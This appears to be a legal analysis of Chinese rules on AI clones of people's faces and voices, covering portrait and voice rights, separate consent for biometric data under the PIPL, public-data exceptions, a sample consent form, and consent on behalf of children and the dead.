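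Under the image rule, someone infringes a person's rights in name, portrait and so on if, without consent, they use AI to process that person's name, portrait or similar traits, generate a recognisable virtual image of the person, and use and publish it. Under the voice rule, someone infringes a person's voice interest if, without consent, they use that person's voice as training material and imitate its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style to generate recognisable synthetic speech. A separate reputation rule covers anyone who lowers a person's standing by making a virtual figure or synthetic voice misbehave or spread falsehoods. This rule does not include the condition "without consent", so a licence to copy someone's face would be a poor defence to defamation.

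The image rule includes use and publication, while the voice rule includes only the recognisable result. An English reader could easily miss this difference because Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* omits use and publication from its summary of the image rule.

Suppose the cosmetics brand has cloned its host's face and voice without asking but has not yet put either on air. On the wording of Article 4 alone, the brand has already infringed the host's voice interest but not yet their portrait right.

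Under the Civil Code, that difference mostly disappears. Article 1019 covers making a portrait as well as using or publishing it, and the Supreme People's Court cannot repeal part of a statute by issuing an opinion. Article 4 is best read as describing clear cases of infringement, without implying that everything else is lawful. The host could still sue over the unused face, but would have to rely on Article 1019 because no sentence in the Opinion fits the facts.

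The voice rule's reference to training could also cause trouble. Some cloning software can copy a voice without further training, using only a few seconds of speech that the user supplies when asking for the clone. An engineer would not call that clip "training material". A company could also hire a human mimic to imitate a singer and train the model on the mimic. In both cases listeners would hear the singer, but the company could argue that the voice rule doesn't apply because it never trained on the singer's voice. The Code again avoids this problem, because Articles 1019 and 1023 do not mention training. A claimant would be wise to plead the Code first and cite the Opinion in support.

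The drafters most likely took the voice rule from Yin's case. Both the rule and the judgment list timbre, intonation and pronunciation style, and the software company in that case had trained its product on her recording. If so, the rule's reference to training reflects the facts of one dispute more than a decision to exempt other methods of cloning.

A company that has collected recordings from the internet might also try to rely on Article 6 of the Opinion. Under that article, training a model on lawfully public personal information generally does not infringe anyone's rights, provided the company stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not clearly refused. But the company still needs consent if the effect on the person's rights is significant. *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), an account of the drafting in the court's newspaper, lists factors for judging what is reasonable, including the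 purpose of the processing, the sensitivity of the information and the uses the person could have expected when making it public. Someone who publishes a podcast might expect a company to use it, along with thousands of others, to improve speech recognition, but hardly anyone would expect a company to sell a clone of their voice. Article 6 would therefore be a weak defence for voice cloning.

### The exceptions, and how far they stretch

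If people can recognise the person, the remaining question is whether the law excuses the use. Article 1020 permits the following without consent, as long as the user acts reasonably:

- using a portrait that the person has already made public, as far as necessary, for personal study, art appreciation, classroom teaching or scientific research
- making, using or publishing a portrait for news reporting, where this is unavoidable
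- making, using or publishing a portrait, within what is necessary, so that a state body can perform its legal duties
- making, using or publishing a portrait to show a particular public environment, where this is unavoidable
- other acts that protect the public interest or the lawful interests of the person portrayed

Article 999 overlaps with this list but covers more than portraits. It allows reasonable use of someone's name, portrait or personal information for news reporting, "supervision by public opinion" (the usual Chinese term for media criticism of officials and companies) and similar purposes in the public interest. Anyone who goes beyond reasonable use is liable. Article 1023 applies the portrait exceptions to voice as well.

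These exceptions suit filming people or showing existing footage better than generating new likenesses. A television station reporting on the fake livestreams of Wen Zhengrong could broadcast a clip without her consent, because it can hardly avoid showing what one looked like. It could not generate its own copy of Wen to read out the report, because the story doesn't make that unavoidable. The study exception covers the use of a portrait that is already public and does not mention making a new one, so a student who generates a talking copy of a lecturer for a class project is relying on a generous reading.

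Satire has no exception of its own. A comedian might make an AI copy of a property developer sing an apology to the people still waiting for their flats. The comedian would probably rely on Article 999 and argue that the song criticises a company on a matter of public interest. That is a respectable argument, particularly if the developer did leave the flats unfinished and no viewer could mistake the song for a real statement.

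The developer would reply that the comedian could have made the same criticism publicly without copying anyone's face, and that Article 1019 specifically forbids vilifying or forging a portrait. The developer might also invoke the Opinion's reputation rule if the lyrics contain a false confession. A realistic clone strengthens each of these points. Cheng's case is the closest of the eight Beijing cases, but it doesn't settle much, because Sun was sexually humiliating a private person and making no public point. On the text alone, though, the comedian is taking a serious risk. Performing the song in person, in a wig, would be much safer, because the audience would see the comedian and not a forgery of the developer.

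Parts of a historical documentary are easier to defend. A director making a film about the opening of the Shanghai stock exchange in 1990 might want to include a broker who is still alive and has refused to take part. The director can argue that showing archive footage of the broker on the trading floor is a reasonable use in the public interest, under both Article 999 and the last item in Article 1020. The footage shows something that happened, and the film would be a weaker historical account without it.

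The director has a much weaker case for generating a young version of the broker to re-enact a phone call that nobody recorded. The scene would put invented words and gestures on a recognisable face, and an actor could play it instead. Cloning the broker's voice to read from the broker's own published memoir falls in between. The words would be genuine, but the director would still be making a new voice recording of somebody who had declined to give one. An actor could read the passage just as well, so a judge might struggle to see why the clone was reasonable. Labelling the reconstruction would make viewers less likely to be deceived, but it would not replace the broker's consent.

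Because the Code prevails over the CAC's rules, these exceptions should still apply even if the final version of the draft's likeness rule does not mention them.

### An exact clone

The court in Beijing has already heard a case about a cloned voice used to sell products. In 2024 Li, who is well known in China for work on education and parenting, found a shop promoting several parenting books with footage from Li's public talks and classes. The promoter had added an AI voice very close to Li's own. The judges found that it matched Li's voice in timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. The subject of the books made viewers more likely to connect the voice with Li, because people who watch parenting videos know Li.

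The promoter needed consent for both the face and the voice, even though the footage was already public, because selling books is not among the exceptions. The shop was liable along with the promoter it had engaged, even though it had not made the video.

The cosmetics brand would be in the same position with its host, or with an employee who is not famous but whom customers and colleagues can recognise. A company making an exact clone can ask for permission without first debating whether the person is recognisable.

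### A lookalike with another name

A drinks company asks a famous singer to appear in its advertisements, and she refuses. The company's designers then create a virtual woman called "Luna", who has the singer's jawline, the mole beside her mouth and the gesture she uses to end every concert. A voice actor gives Luna a voice similar to the singer's.

Giving Luna a new name does not settle whether the singer's consent is needed. The test under Article 1018 is whether people can identify the singer from the image, and many would do so before reading the caption. A judge could consider the features together, much as in the AI companion case. 何 and colleagues also describe a reputation case in which a judge in Jiangxi province had to match an online persona to a real person. The judge considered the persona's personal characteristics, surroundings, relationships, and online and offline activities,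 as well as how the general public would see it. The same factors would work well for Luna. If her backstory says she grew up in the singer's home town and she launches her first drink on the singer's birthday, using her without consent will be very hard to defend.

The answer changes if the designers give Luna a different face and keep only the singer's silver fringe and white boots. Liao's case suggests that this kind of styling does not amount to a portrait, although the singer or the costume designer might have some other claim. Designs between these two are harder to judge. None of the cases sets a safe percentage of similarity, and Shi's case shows the risk of relying on software to supply one. The drinks company could show the finished advertisement to people who know the singer's work, ask them without prompting who they see, and keep the answers. If several of them name the singer,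 the company needs her consent or a new design.

Whether an image is a portrait does not depend on what its designers intended. But an email that reads "make her look like the one who turned us down" would help the singer prove that the company was at fault.

### A face blended from many people

The studio that blended five hundred volunteers' faces into one unrecognisable face does not need their consent under the Code's portrait rules either, though their face data is a separate matter. The studio may own the figure as an artistic work. In another case, the Beijing Internet Court treated two virtual humans as artistic works because a production team had designed them rather than taking them directly from real people.

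Whether consent is needed depends more on whom the result resembles than on how many faces went into it. If a blend of three film stars still looks like one of them, the studio needs that star's consent, however small a share the software assigned to the face. If viewers can recognise two of the stars, the studio should ask both. The same applies to voices. The company that defeated Shi said it had combined open-source and licensed recordings into a new voice, and it had the paperwork for its licensed material. Keeping a record of what went into a blend makes it much easier for a studio to answer an accusation of copying.

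A blended or invented face can also resemble a stranger by accident. Article 1018 protects the image of a particular person, and a face the studio created without ever seeing her is arguably not her image. The Opinion makes fault the normal basis of liability for harm done with AI, according to *以人为本智能向善* (2026), another report in the court's newspaper, so an accidental resemblance should not normally lead to damages. The studio might still have to stop using the face, or apologise as the technology company did to Yin. Once the stranger has sent the studio her photograph, it can no longer say it didn't know about the resemblance, so any videos it makes with the face after that are much riskier.

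## Obtaining separate consent for face and voice data

A company's duties under the PIPL begin when it collects someone's face or voice data, even if nobody will recognise that person in the finished figure. For example, if a studio invents a presenter's face and hires a performer to move it through motion capture, the software's records of the performer's facial movements are the performer's personal information. The CAC seems to have considered such performers. According to Han Kun's overview, the draft would forbid anyone to infringe the personal information rights of the real person who drives a virtual human.

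### How Liao won without a recognisable face

Liao, the short-video blogger whose portrait right claim failed, won on data protection. The company argued that its videos came from lawful sources, that the faces in its templates were not Liao's, and that it had not processed Liao's personal information because a third party supplied the face-swapping technology.

According to the Beijing Internet Court's collection, to put a face from a still photograph into Liao's videos, the software had to merge features of the photograph with some of the facial features and expressions in the original video. The judges held that this involved collecting, using and analysing Liao's personal information, and the company had no consent for any of it.

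A company therefore cannot avoid the data rules by erasing a face, because the software has to process the face to erase it. Using a supplier did not help the company either. The court's summary does not explain why, but under the PIPL, whoever decides the purpose and method of processing bears the duty. This company had chosen the videos and charged users for the templates.

Each template also involved a second person, the one in the photograph. Viewers would have recognised that person, who could have had both a portrait claim and a data claim if the company had not asked for consent.

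The case does not settle whether ticking a box to accept general terms would have been enough. The summary refers only to "consent", and it describes Liao's face data as personal information without calling it sensitive. The judges did not need to go further, because the company had no consent of any kind.

### From legal basis to impact assessment

The PIPL requires separate consent for face and voice data if the data is sensitive. A cosmetics brand that wants to clone its livestream host has to complete several steps before recording.

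A company first needs a legal basis under Article 13. This can be consent, but it can also be necessity for a contract with the person or for personnel management, a legal duty, an emergency, news reporting in the public interest, or the reasonable use of information that is already public. A company that has one of these other bases does not generally need consent.

The brand may want to rely on the contract ground, since it already has a contract with the host. That argument is reasonable if the contract is for a digital copy, but weak if it covers only ordinary livestreams, because the host can present lipstick without being copied. The personnel ground is weak for the shop that copies an employee's face, because using the copy to answer customers' questions about refunds is not personnel management.

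Lawyers have long disagreed about whether sensitive information needs separate consent even when a company has another legal basis for using it. Article 29 states the requirement without exceptions. But the State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, list it among the duties of companies that rely on consent, which supports the view that it applies only to them.

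Article 7 of the Draft Measures would make the contract argument riskier. According to Huang Chunlin's guide for retailers, the article requires companies to obtain separate consent "lawfully". The brand could argue that "lawfully" allows companies to rely on the PIPL's legal grounds other than consent, but a single word is weak support for that reading.

The three activities named in Article 7 seem to cover most of the work. Modelling would include training the host's digital copy, and image generation would include producing its appearance. Scene construction probably means building the setting, which matters if a company scans a real shop with staff and customers inside. Article 7 doesn't list voice cloning, but the words "other activities" could include it.

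Article 14 of the PIPL requires consent to be informed, voluntary and explicit. It also requires the company to ask again if it changes the purpose, the method or the type of information. For example, a brand that has a host's consent to scan their face for a virtual make-up mirror must ask again before making a digital clone of them.

The Supreme People's Court's 2021 interpretation on facial recognition is stricter about how companies ask for consent. Judges must reject a defence of consent if the company bundled permission to use face data with other permissions or forced the person to agree. The interpretation concerns facial recognition technology, so it may apply to cloning only by analogy, but a judge would find it hard to justify accepting bundled consent for cloning when it is unacceptable for facial recognition.

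The brand then has to give notice. Article 17 requires it to state, prominently and in clear language:

- its name and contact details
- the purpose and method of the processing
- the types of information and how long it will keep them
- how the person can exercise their rights

For sensitive information, Article 30 also requires the company to explain why the processing is necessary and how it will affect the person's rights. Huang writes only that the draft requires the company to "fully" inform the person, so these two articles would presumably determine what the company must tell them.

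Under the 2025 national standard on sensitive personal information, a company should notify people in a way they will notice, such as a pop-up, a text message or a voice prompt. If it collects data continuously, it should keep a reminder in view or repeat it, according to Morgan Lewis. A brand that records three months of livestreams as training material should therefore remind the host throughout that period, as well as providing a form on the first morning.

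A project can be unlawful even if the notice is perfect and the person consents. Under Article 28, a company may process sensitive information only for a specific purpose, with sufficient necessity and under strict protection. The standard also advises companies not to collect sensitive information if ordinary information would do. The cosmetics brand can argue that it needs its host's face because customers come to see that particular host. The shop may struggle to justify using a real employee's face for its refund assistant, even with the employee's consent, because a designer could invent one.

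Article 14 of the draft has a similar limit. Neither text specifies how necessary a commercial clone has to be. A regulator who took "sufficient necessity" literally could object to most of the industry. The CAC probably doesn't intend this, since it says it wants the industry to develop.

The PIPL does not define separate consent, but the State Council's regulations describe it as specific and explicit consent that a person gives for one particular kind of processing. Under the standard, a company should not combine it with consent for ordinary information or use a single request to cover several purposes. DLA Piper's *China definition and handling of sensitive personal information helpfully clarified* (2025) notes that organisations may have to rewrite their Chinese consent forms as a result.

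The company can ask on a dedicated page, by telephone or by text message, as long as the person then does something to agree. Actively submitting the information can also count as separate consent, so someone who uploads their own selfie to an avatar app after a proper notice has probably given it. Uploading a friend's selfie does not give the friend's consent.

It isn't always obvious how finely to divide the purposes. Cloning the host and improving the software vendor's general voice model are clearly two purposes. Copying the host's face and voice for the same livestream is arguably one, but adding a second consent box takes the brand almost no effort.

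Morgan Lewis also reports that the standard requires written consent for sensitive information unless a law provides otherwise. This seems to conflict with Article 29 of the PIPL, which requires written consent only where another law or administrative regulation does. The firm's examples, such as human genetic resources and credit reports, look like special cases rather than examples of a general rule. A brand need not treat consent given by ticking a box online as invalid, though a signature is better evidence if the host later denies agreeing.

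Articles 55 and 56 of the PIPL also require a company to carry out an impact assessment before it processes face or voice data. The company must examine whether its purpose and method are lawful and necessary, how the processing will affect the person, and whether its protection matches the risk. It must keep the report for at least three years. Huang does not mention an assessment when summarizing draft Article 7, but the PIPL requires one anyway.

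The report can also become evidence about consent. If the brand warned in its own assessment that a thief could use the voice model to deceive the host's family, but left that out of its notice to the host, it will have trouble arguing that the host understood the risk.

Under the standard, a company that handles the sensitive information of more than 100,000 people should appoint a personal information protection officer from its management team. This may apply to an app that lets the public create avatars. The existing legal threshold is one million people, counting all personal information, according to DLA Piper.

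### Whether an ordinary photograph is sensitive

The necessity test and the separate consent requirement both depend on the data being sensitive. The PIPL lists biometric information as sensitive but does not say whether the term covers an ordinary photograph or recording. It might cover only a faceprint or voiceprint, the measurements that software extracts to tell one person from another.

Wang Yuwei and Li Sixiao (2020) interpreted the previous national standard in *第一案之后*, an analysis for the law firm Guantao. They distinguished a face photograph from the features extracted from it, and thought the photograph counted as biometric information only if software could extract such features and the company would use the picture to identify or verify someone. A blurred picture, or a clear one that nobody would use for identification, fell outside the category, although it could be sensitive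 for another reason, such as revealing someone's sexual orientation.

That test works well for a face scanner at an office door but badly for cloning. The cosmetics brand already knows who its host is and wants to reproduce the host's face, not verify the host's identity. Read literally, the second condition would exclude hours of high-resolution footage of the host from the biometric category, even though someone could use it to impersonate the host convincingly.

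The 2025 standard did not settle the matter. Its list of sensitive information still includes photographs on resident identity cards, which would be unnecessary if every clear photograph of a face were already sensitive. This supports the narrow view, but only modestly, because drafters often include overlapping examples in such lists.

The standard also keeps the PIPL's general harm test. DLA Piper considers this test decisive, so information on the list may not be sensitive, and ordinary information may become sensitive when combined with other information. Morgan Lewis adds that companies must treat information as sensitive if a law defines it that way. A voluntary standard cannot take biometric information off the PIPL's list, so the harm test can only add to the statutory category.

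The Deep Synthesis Provisions are better evidence of the CAC's own view. Article 14 refers to tools for editing "faces, human voices and other biometric information". People use such tools to edit pictures and recordings, and rarely to edit faceprints. The CAC therefore seems to have regarded the picture or recording itself as biometric, at least when someone puts it into software that alters faces or voices. The CAC also wrote the Draft Measures, so it would probably read Article 7 the same way.

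Chinese writers have increasingly looked at how a company uses information when judging whether it is sensitive. Wang Liming (2022), in *敏感个人信息保护的基本问题*, argued that the statutory categories should come first, with context as a supplement. In *最高法发布意见*, the intellectual property lawyer You Yunting (2026) describes a reading on which an ordinary photograph on display is not usually sensitive, while a photograph taken for a face scan is. On the same reading, a photograph can also become sensitive when its use threatens someone's dignity. You Yunting's example is the Grok chatbot feature that put women into swimsuits. Those pictures are a closer comparison for cloning than the face scan is, because nobody was using them for identification.

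Even on the narrow view, a company may produce a faceprint or voiceprint while making a clone, because of how the software works. A program that animates a face usually has to track the position of the eyes, mouth and jaw. Many voice-cloning systems reduce a recording to a list of numbers that represents the speaker, and some do this with a component taken from software that verifies speakers' identities.

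The most defensible answer is that it depends on the use. If the brand prints the host's photograph in a staff newsletter, it is handling ordinary personal information. If it loads the same photograph into cloning software, it should treat the photograph as sensitive. A working copy of someone's face or voice can damage their reputation or help a fraudster, which is the kind of harm the PIPL describes. Huang reaches much the same conclusion, writing that a company that collects facial features, voice data, movement patterns and speech habits to make a digital human is very likely processing sensitive information. (Speech habits look doubtful on their own, since a list of the host's favourite phrases is hardly biometric.)

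This answer is less certain for a photograph that is one of millions in a general training set, and least certain for an artist who only looks at one while drawing. No court has decided the point in any of the cases described here. But the brand has to ask the host for permission anyway, so treating the footage as sensitive adds just one page. If the brand wrongly treats the footage as not sensitive, it may have built the whole clone without valid consent.

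The CAC's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) do not apply to research on facial recognition or to the training of its algorithms. This exemption, which the English edition from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls a loophole, is of little use to a company making virtual humans. The Chinese text exempts these activities only from "these Measures", so the PIPL still governs the same data.

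### Who has to ask

| Text | Who has the duty | What they must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPL, Article 29 | Whoever decides the purpose and method of processing | Obtain the person's separate consent | In force |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 14 | Providers and technical supporters of face- or voice-editing tools | Prompt users to inform the person and obtain separate consent | In force |
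| Draft Measures, Article 7 | Any organisation or individual using sensitive data to build a virtual human | Fully inform the person and obtain separate consent | Proposed |

The Deep Synthesis duty is the easiest to satisfy, because Article 14 does not say that a vendor must check whether its customers followed the prompt. Han Kun recommends a separate consent pop-up in the editing process, which works if people are editing their own faces. But if the brand's marketing assistant uploads footage of the host, the pop-up appears on the assistant's screen, and the assistant cannot consent for the host. The vendor may then have complied with Article 14 while the brand breaks the PIPL.

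The wording of Article 14 also leaves a gap, because it covers functions for "editing" faces and voices, whereas Article 15, on security assessments, covers tools that "generate or edit" them. The vendor of a program that reads any text aloud in a cloned voice could argue that Article 14 does not apply because the program generates speech rather than editing it. Draft Article 7 would avoid this argument because it depends on what someone does with the data, not on the type of tool.

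English summaries can make the draft look narrower than it is, because the duty would also apply to a brand that only buys a digital virtual-human service. MLex's *China proposes rules for digital virtual-human services* (2026) describes a duty on "providers" that use real people's sensitive data. Mok (2026), in *Legislation Roundup*, correctly calls the requirement separate consent but applies it to digital avatar services.

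Under the PIPL, a vendor that only follows the brand's instructions can rely on the brand to obtain consent. If the vendor keeps the host's recordings to improve its own products, it needs its own legal basis because it is using them for its own purpose. Article 23 also requires the brand to get the host's separate consent before giving the recordings to a company that will use them independently. Yin's case showed that an agreement between the two companies does not replace the host's consent.

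The draft would push companies to settle this in advance. According to *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services*, service providers would have to sign agreements with their technical supporters and service users on how they collect, use and store data. Huang advises retailers to attach the depicted person's written authorisation to the supply contract. This is sensible, provided someone checks that the authorisation covers what the vendor plans to do.

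The PIPL does not apply to people who handle personal information for personal or family affairs. Someone who makes a talking birthday card from a sister's photograph and shows it at dinner therefore does not need her separate consent under that law. The exemption would not cover posting the card on a public account to attract customers.

### Photographs and recordings that are already public

A company that uses material people have already put online may still need their consent. Article 27 of the PIPL allows companies to use lawfully public information within a reasonable scope, but the person can refuse, and the company needs consent if the use would significantly affect them. Article 6 of the SPC Opinion sets essentially the same terms for AI training.

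The word "lawfully" in Article 27 excludes some publicly available material. If a woman's former boyfriend posts her private videos, they have not been lawfully made public, so anyone who downloads them cannot rely on Article 27.

Zhou Jiahai, head of the Supreme People's Court's research office, said that Article 6 of the Opinion balances the protection of personal information against the growth of the industry, according to China Youth Daily. The rule's meaning for faces and voices is disputed, and You Yunting sets out two readings. Under the first, faces and voices are biometric, so a developer needs separate consent even if they are public. Under the second, an ordinary public photograph may not be sensitive, so a developer can sometimes use it without consent.

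You thinks the court prefers the second reading but could not say so because the PIPL is clear. You bases this on the court's explanatory note. According to You, the court accepts in the note that asking everyone for consent would be a huge technical and commercial obstacle, then tells judges to assess the risk of using public sensitive information case by case. You finds this evasive and argues that the law already requires separate consent for biometric data, so there is nothing left to assess.

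Always requiring separate consent to process public sensitive information may be too strict. Article 27 of the PIPL does not exclude sensitive information, and Article 13 makes the use of public information a separate legal basis. The 2025 standard calls for separate consent for such processing when the company's own assessment finds a significant effect on the person. That condition would be pointless if separate consent were always necessary. The standard is voluntary and cannot settle what the PIPL means, but it shows that the more flexible reading is more than an attempt to help AI companies.

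According to the court newspaper's account of the drafting, one member of the court's adjudication committee wanted the Opinion to make AI companies and courts more careful with personal information, so not everyone at the court was trying to make training easier.

The dispute matters much more to a company training a general model than to one copying a particular person. You compares two developers who collect the same holiday snapshot. One wants its model to learn what human faces look like in general, while the other wants to match the face to a name and generate new expressions for that person. The second developer's use clearly has a significant effect, so it needs consent on either reading. The Opinion requires consent "in accordance with the law" in such cases, and the PIPL requires that consent to be separate when the information is sensitive.

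In You's view, developers probably cannot keep the two uses apart. A model trained on millions of named photographs may be able to produce a new picture of one of those people whether or not its makers intended it. You's example is a leading Chinese video generator that let users make clips of Hollywood stars on its first day and blocked such clips on the second, after film companies protested. If a filter could block the clips overnight, the model already had the ability to make them. A judge should therefore give limited weight to a developer's claim that it only wanted to learn about faces in general, especially if it was selling celebrity lookalikes.

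The influencer Baicai said that *Peach Blossom Hairpin* had copied his New Year photographs. He had posted them himself, so they were lawfully public, and a producer could look at them for costume ideas. But he could hardly have expected anyone to build a drama character from his face, and the effect on him would be significant. If the producer did use the photographs that way, it needed his consent.

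Platform terms can narrow the permitted use. According to You, the court's note says that a platform probably exceeds the reasonable scope if it promises not to train AI on users' posts and then does so. It is less clear whether a platform stays within that scope by announcing in its privacy policy that it will train on everything. The announcement changes what users can expect, but it does not obtain their separate consent, so the platform should not rely on it alone for faces and voices that the platform treats as sensitive.

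The right to refuse is hard to exercise because people rarely know who is using their photographs. A blogger can write "no AI training" on a profile, and a company that later copies the page would struggle to claim it never saw the refusal, but the notice does nothing about copies made before it was posted. Wang Wanqing (2026), in *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径*, proposes that developers disclose their training data after releasing a product, so that people can intervene. But You expects the data to remain a black box, and developers who are unsure whether their training was lawful have a strong reason not to disclose it.

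A company that uses automated tools to collect publicly available images of faces also departs from the 2025 standard. Morgan Lewis says the standard does not permit using scripts or bots to extract sensitive information from websites. DLA Piper says it recommends against this, which is more accurate because the standard is voluntary. Either way, the company could not cite the standard as proof of good practice.

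### A notice that would pass and one that would fail

Suppose a fictional brand, Rosehip Cosmetics, wants to clone its host. It could give the host this page on its own, before recording anything:

> Rosehip Cosmetics (registered name, telephone number and email address) would like to film your face for two days and build one digital copy of you. The copy would sell our lipsticks on our Douyin channel when you are off air.
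>
> We would collect video of your face, and our software would measure its shape and movements. We need your face because our customers come to the channel to see you. Our supplier (name and contact details) would process the video on our instructions and could not use it for anything else. We would delete the video and the model on 31 December 2027.
>
> If somebody stole the model, they could make videos of you saying things you never said, or try to pass a face check in your name. We would encrypt the model and limit access to three employees.
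>
> You can write to the address above to see, correct or delete your data, or to withdraw your consent. You may say no. Your present work and pay would not change.
>
> ☐ I agree that Rosehip may use my face data to build this digital copy.
>
> ☐ I agree that Rosehip may show the copy to the public on its Douyin channel.
>
> Signature and date

This notice should meet the legal requirements if everything in it is true. It contains what Article 17 requires, and the sentences about customers and theft explain why the processing is necessary and how it affects the host, which Article 30 also requires. The host can refuse without losing work, which supports the claim that any agreement is voluntary. The notice has a second box because Article 25 requires separate consent before a company makes someone's personal information public. Rosehip would use a second page for the host's voice.

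The page covers only data, so Rosehip still needs a licence for the host's likeness. It would also have to ask again before using the copy to sell anything other than lipstick.

Now suppose that Rosehip relies on this message, which the host sees when logging in to check the week's shifts:

> By continuing, you accept our Terms of Service and Privacy Policy. Rosehip and its partners may collect your image, voice, contact details and work records to provide and improve our services, including digital human services. We will keep this information for as long as the law permits. The Help Centre has more information.

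This consent request fails even though it mentions digital humans. The host agrees to everything with one click, so the consent is not separate. "Improve our services" is not a specific purpose, the partners are unnamed, and the host cannot tell when Rosehip will delete the data or what could go wrong. The host also has to click to find out when to come to work, so it is hard to call the consent voluntary.

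Even if Rosehip filled in every missing detail and added a box marked "I agree", its message would not obtain separate consent if that box covered all the terms. The host must be able to refuse the face scan, accept the other terms and still see the shifts.

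## Who can consent for children, the dead and performers under contract

Rosehip's notice works only if the person in the video signs it, but often someone else offers to sign, such as a parent, a widow or a talent agency. Under Chinese law, a parent can sign for a young child, but nobody has a clear power to sign for the dead. A brand that relies on an agency's signature for a performer's face and voice data is taking a risk.

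### Children and teenagers

The Draft Measures would require separate consent from a parent or guardian before anyone uses the personal information of a child under fourteen for modelling, image generation or scene construction, according to Digital Policy Alert. Article 31 of the PIPL already requires a parent's or guardian's consent for children under fourteen. It does not use the word "separate", but the draft adds little by using it, because the PIPL treats all personal information about children under fourteen as sensitive. Prighter's *Article 28* (2025), a compliance company's English version of the provision, lists children's information alongside biometrics and medical records. A twelve-year-old's name or ordinary photograph is therefore sensitive information.

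The PIPL implies that children can agree to a face scan on their own from the age of fourteen, although they remain minors until eighteen. A licence to use their likeness is a contract, however, and under the Civil Code most people aged eight to seventeen need a guardian's approval for a contract that significant.

| Age | Who consents to the use of face and voice data | Who agrees to the likeness licence |
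|---|---|---|
| Under 8 | Parent or guardian | Parent or guardian |
| 8 to 13 | Parent or guardian | Parent or guardian, or the child with their approval |
| 14 to 17 | The teenager | Parent or guardian, or the teenager with their approval |
| 18 and over | The person | The person |

Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds who live mainly on their own earnings count as adults for contracts, which helps some young performers. CGTN reports that guardian consent is mandatory under fourteen. A brand that relies only on that rule could get valid data consent from other sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds but an unenforceable licence.

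Advertising has stricter rules, and Huang Chunlin points out that the Advertising Law also applies to livestreams by digital humans. Under that law, an advertiser needs a guardian's written consent to use the name or image of anyone without full legal capacity, and it may not use a child under ten as an endorser. A toy company therefore shouldn't have a clone of a real eight-year-old recommend its toys, even if both parents have signed. The law defines an endorser as someone who recommends a product in their own name or image, and the clone uses the child's image, although the company could argue that software is doing the recommending.

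Neither the PIPL nor the summaries of the draft say whether one parent's signature is enough. If the parents are separated, or one objects, the company should ask both. The Civil Code also requires guardians to act in the child's best interests and to respect the child's wishes as far as age and understanding allow. A parent who takes the fee while a twelve-year-old refuses to be scanned is probably breaching that duty, and a company that knew about the refusal would have trouble relying on the parent's signature.

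### When the child grows up and objects

Suppose two parents license a digital copy of their six-year-old daughter to an app that teaches English. Nine years later, her classmates find clips of the copy and play them at lunch, and she wants it deleted.

Under the PIPL, parental consent does not expire when a child turns fourteen, so the app was probably entitled to continue until somebody objected. At fifteen she can withdraw the consent herself, because her own consent is now the one required. A parent would have had to withdraw it for her when she was twelve, and her parents would have had a conflict of interest if they were receiving the fees.

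The draft makes an exception where the parties have "otherwise agreed" about cancelling a figure, in Digital Policy Alert's wording. This could work against her, because her parents would have made that agreement when she was six. The company would argue that her parents had legal authority to agree and that it relied on their agreement when it built a whole course around her. She would answer that the Civil Code does not allow anyone to give up personality rights, and that losing control of her own face into adulthood was never in her best interests. Her argument is stronger than the company's, at least against new lessons. It is harder to apply to recordings that customers have already bought, since child actors can't usually withdraw their films either.

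CGTN words the exception differently, as "unless another legal basis applies". If that wording is closer to the final text, her parents' promise would not be enough by itself, and the company would need another legal basis to keep the figure.

A company can avoid most of this by asking the child for consent again at fourteen and at eighteen, when she can sign the licence alone. It would lose some child characters to refusals, but it would learn of those refusals before a dispute started.

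A separate CAC draft on large data handlers, which 郭 published in August 2026, would require those companies to give guardians a convenient way to consent and to withdraw consent for children under fourteen. The companies would also have to list what each person has agreed to, which would help someone whose parents signed for her when she was six. One criterion for being covered is handling the data of at least ten million people, so a small language app would probably fall outside the proposal.

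### Which relatives can act for the dead

Portrait rights cannot be inherited under the Civil Code, but Article 994 lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue if someone infringes the person's name, portrait, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. Siblings, grandparents and grandchildren can sue only if the dead person left no spouse or children and the parents have also died.

The Code does not rank the spouse, children and parents, so a widow has no priority over her husband's mother. Long-term unmarried partners and great-grandchildren have no claim. For most people, the protection ends when their close relatives have died. Heroes and martyrs are an exception, because public prosecutors can sue on their behalf. CGTN reports that the draft would also ban the use of digital virtual humans to distort the image of these figures for commercial gain.

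Under Article 49 of the PIPL, close relatives can see, copy, correct or delete a dead person's data for their own lawful and legitimate interests, unless the person made other arrangements while alive. The article doesn't mention consenting to new uses. It also doesn't rank the relatives, so if a man leaves a widow and a brother, the brother can ask a company to delete recordings of the man, even though he cannot sue over the avatar the company made from them.

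The SPC Opinion applies Article 994 to AI. National Business Daily (2026) reproduces the rule in *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则*. If someone makes or uses a dead person's virtual image without authorisation, and this infringes the person's name, portrait, reputation or similar interests, courts will support close relatives who sue. Newsgd writes that relatives can seek "damages", but the Chinese text refers to civil liability, which also includes stopping the use and apologising. Stopping the use may matter more than money to a family that wants a video taken down.

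The rule on the dead does not say whose authorisation counts. It also seems to require more than the rule for the living, because relatives must show that the unauthorised avatar infringed the dead person's portrait or reputation. They could argue that copying a face without permission always infringes the portrait. A company could reply that a dignified avatar in a museum infringes nothing. The relatives have the better argument when the avatar is selling something, since the company is then making money from a face it had no permission to use. The rule's list omits voice but is open-ended, so a judge could apply the portrait rules to voice, as the Code does for the living.

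The draft also has rules on the dead, which 段 and colleagues mention but don't describe. Anyone planning an avatar of a dead person should check the CAC's text to see whether relatives have to agree, and whether one relative's agreement is enough.

### When the family objects, or disagrees

The singer and actor Qiao Renliang died in 2016. In March 2024, somebody posted an AI video in which he appeared to tell his family and fans that he had never really left. His father told reporters that nobody had asked the family, that the video reopened old wounds, and that he wanted it taken down. The person who posted it removed it. Under the Opinion, this would now be a fairly easy case, because nobody in the family had agreed and a parent is among the first relatives entitled to sue.

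The case would have been much harder if Qiao's mother had commissioned the video. No published Chinese judgment appears to settle what happens when relatives disagree about an avatar.

Suppose a widow asks a company to build a talking copy of her husband, and his parents object. The company would argue that the avatar is authorised because she is one of the closest relatives. The parents would argue that Article 994 gives each of them a claim and that the widow cannot waive theirs. The text seems to support the parents. The widow did not inherit her husband's portrait right, so her consent is closer to a promise not to sue than to a licence, and his parents made no such promise.

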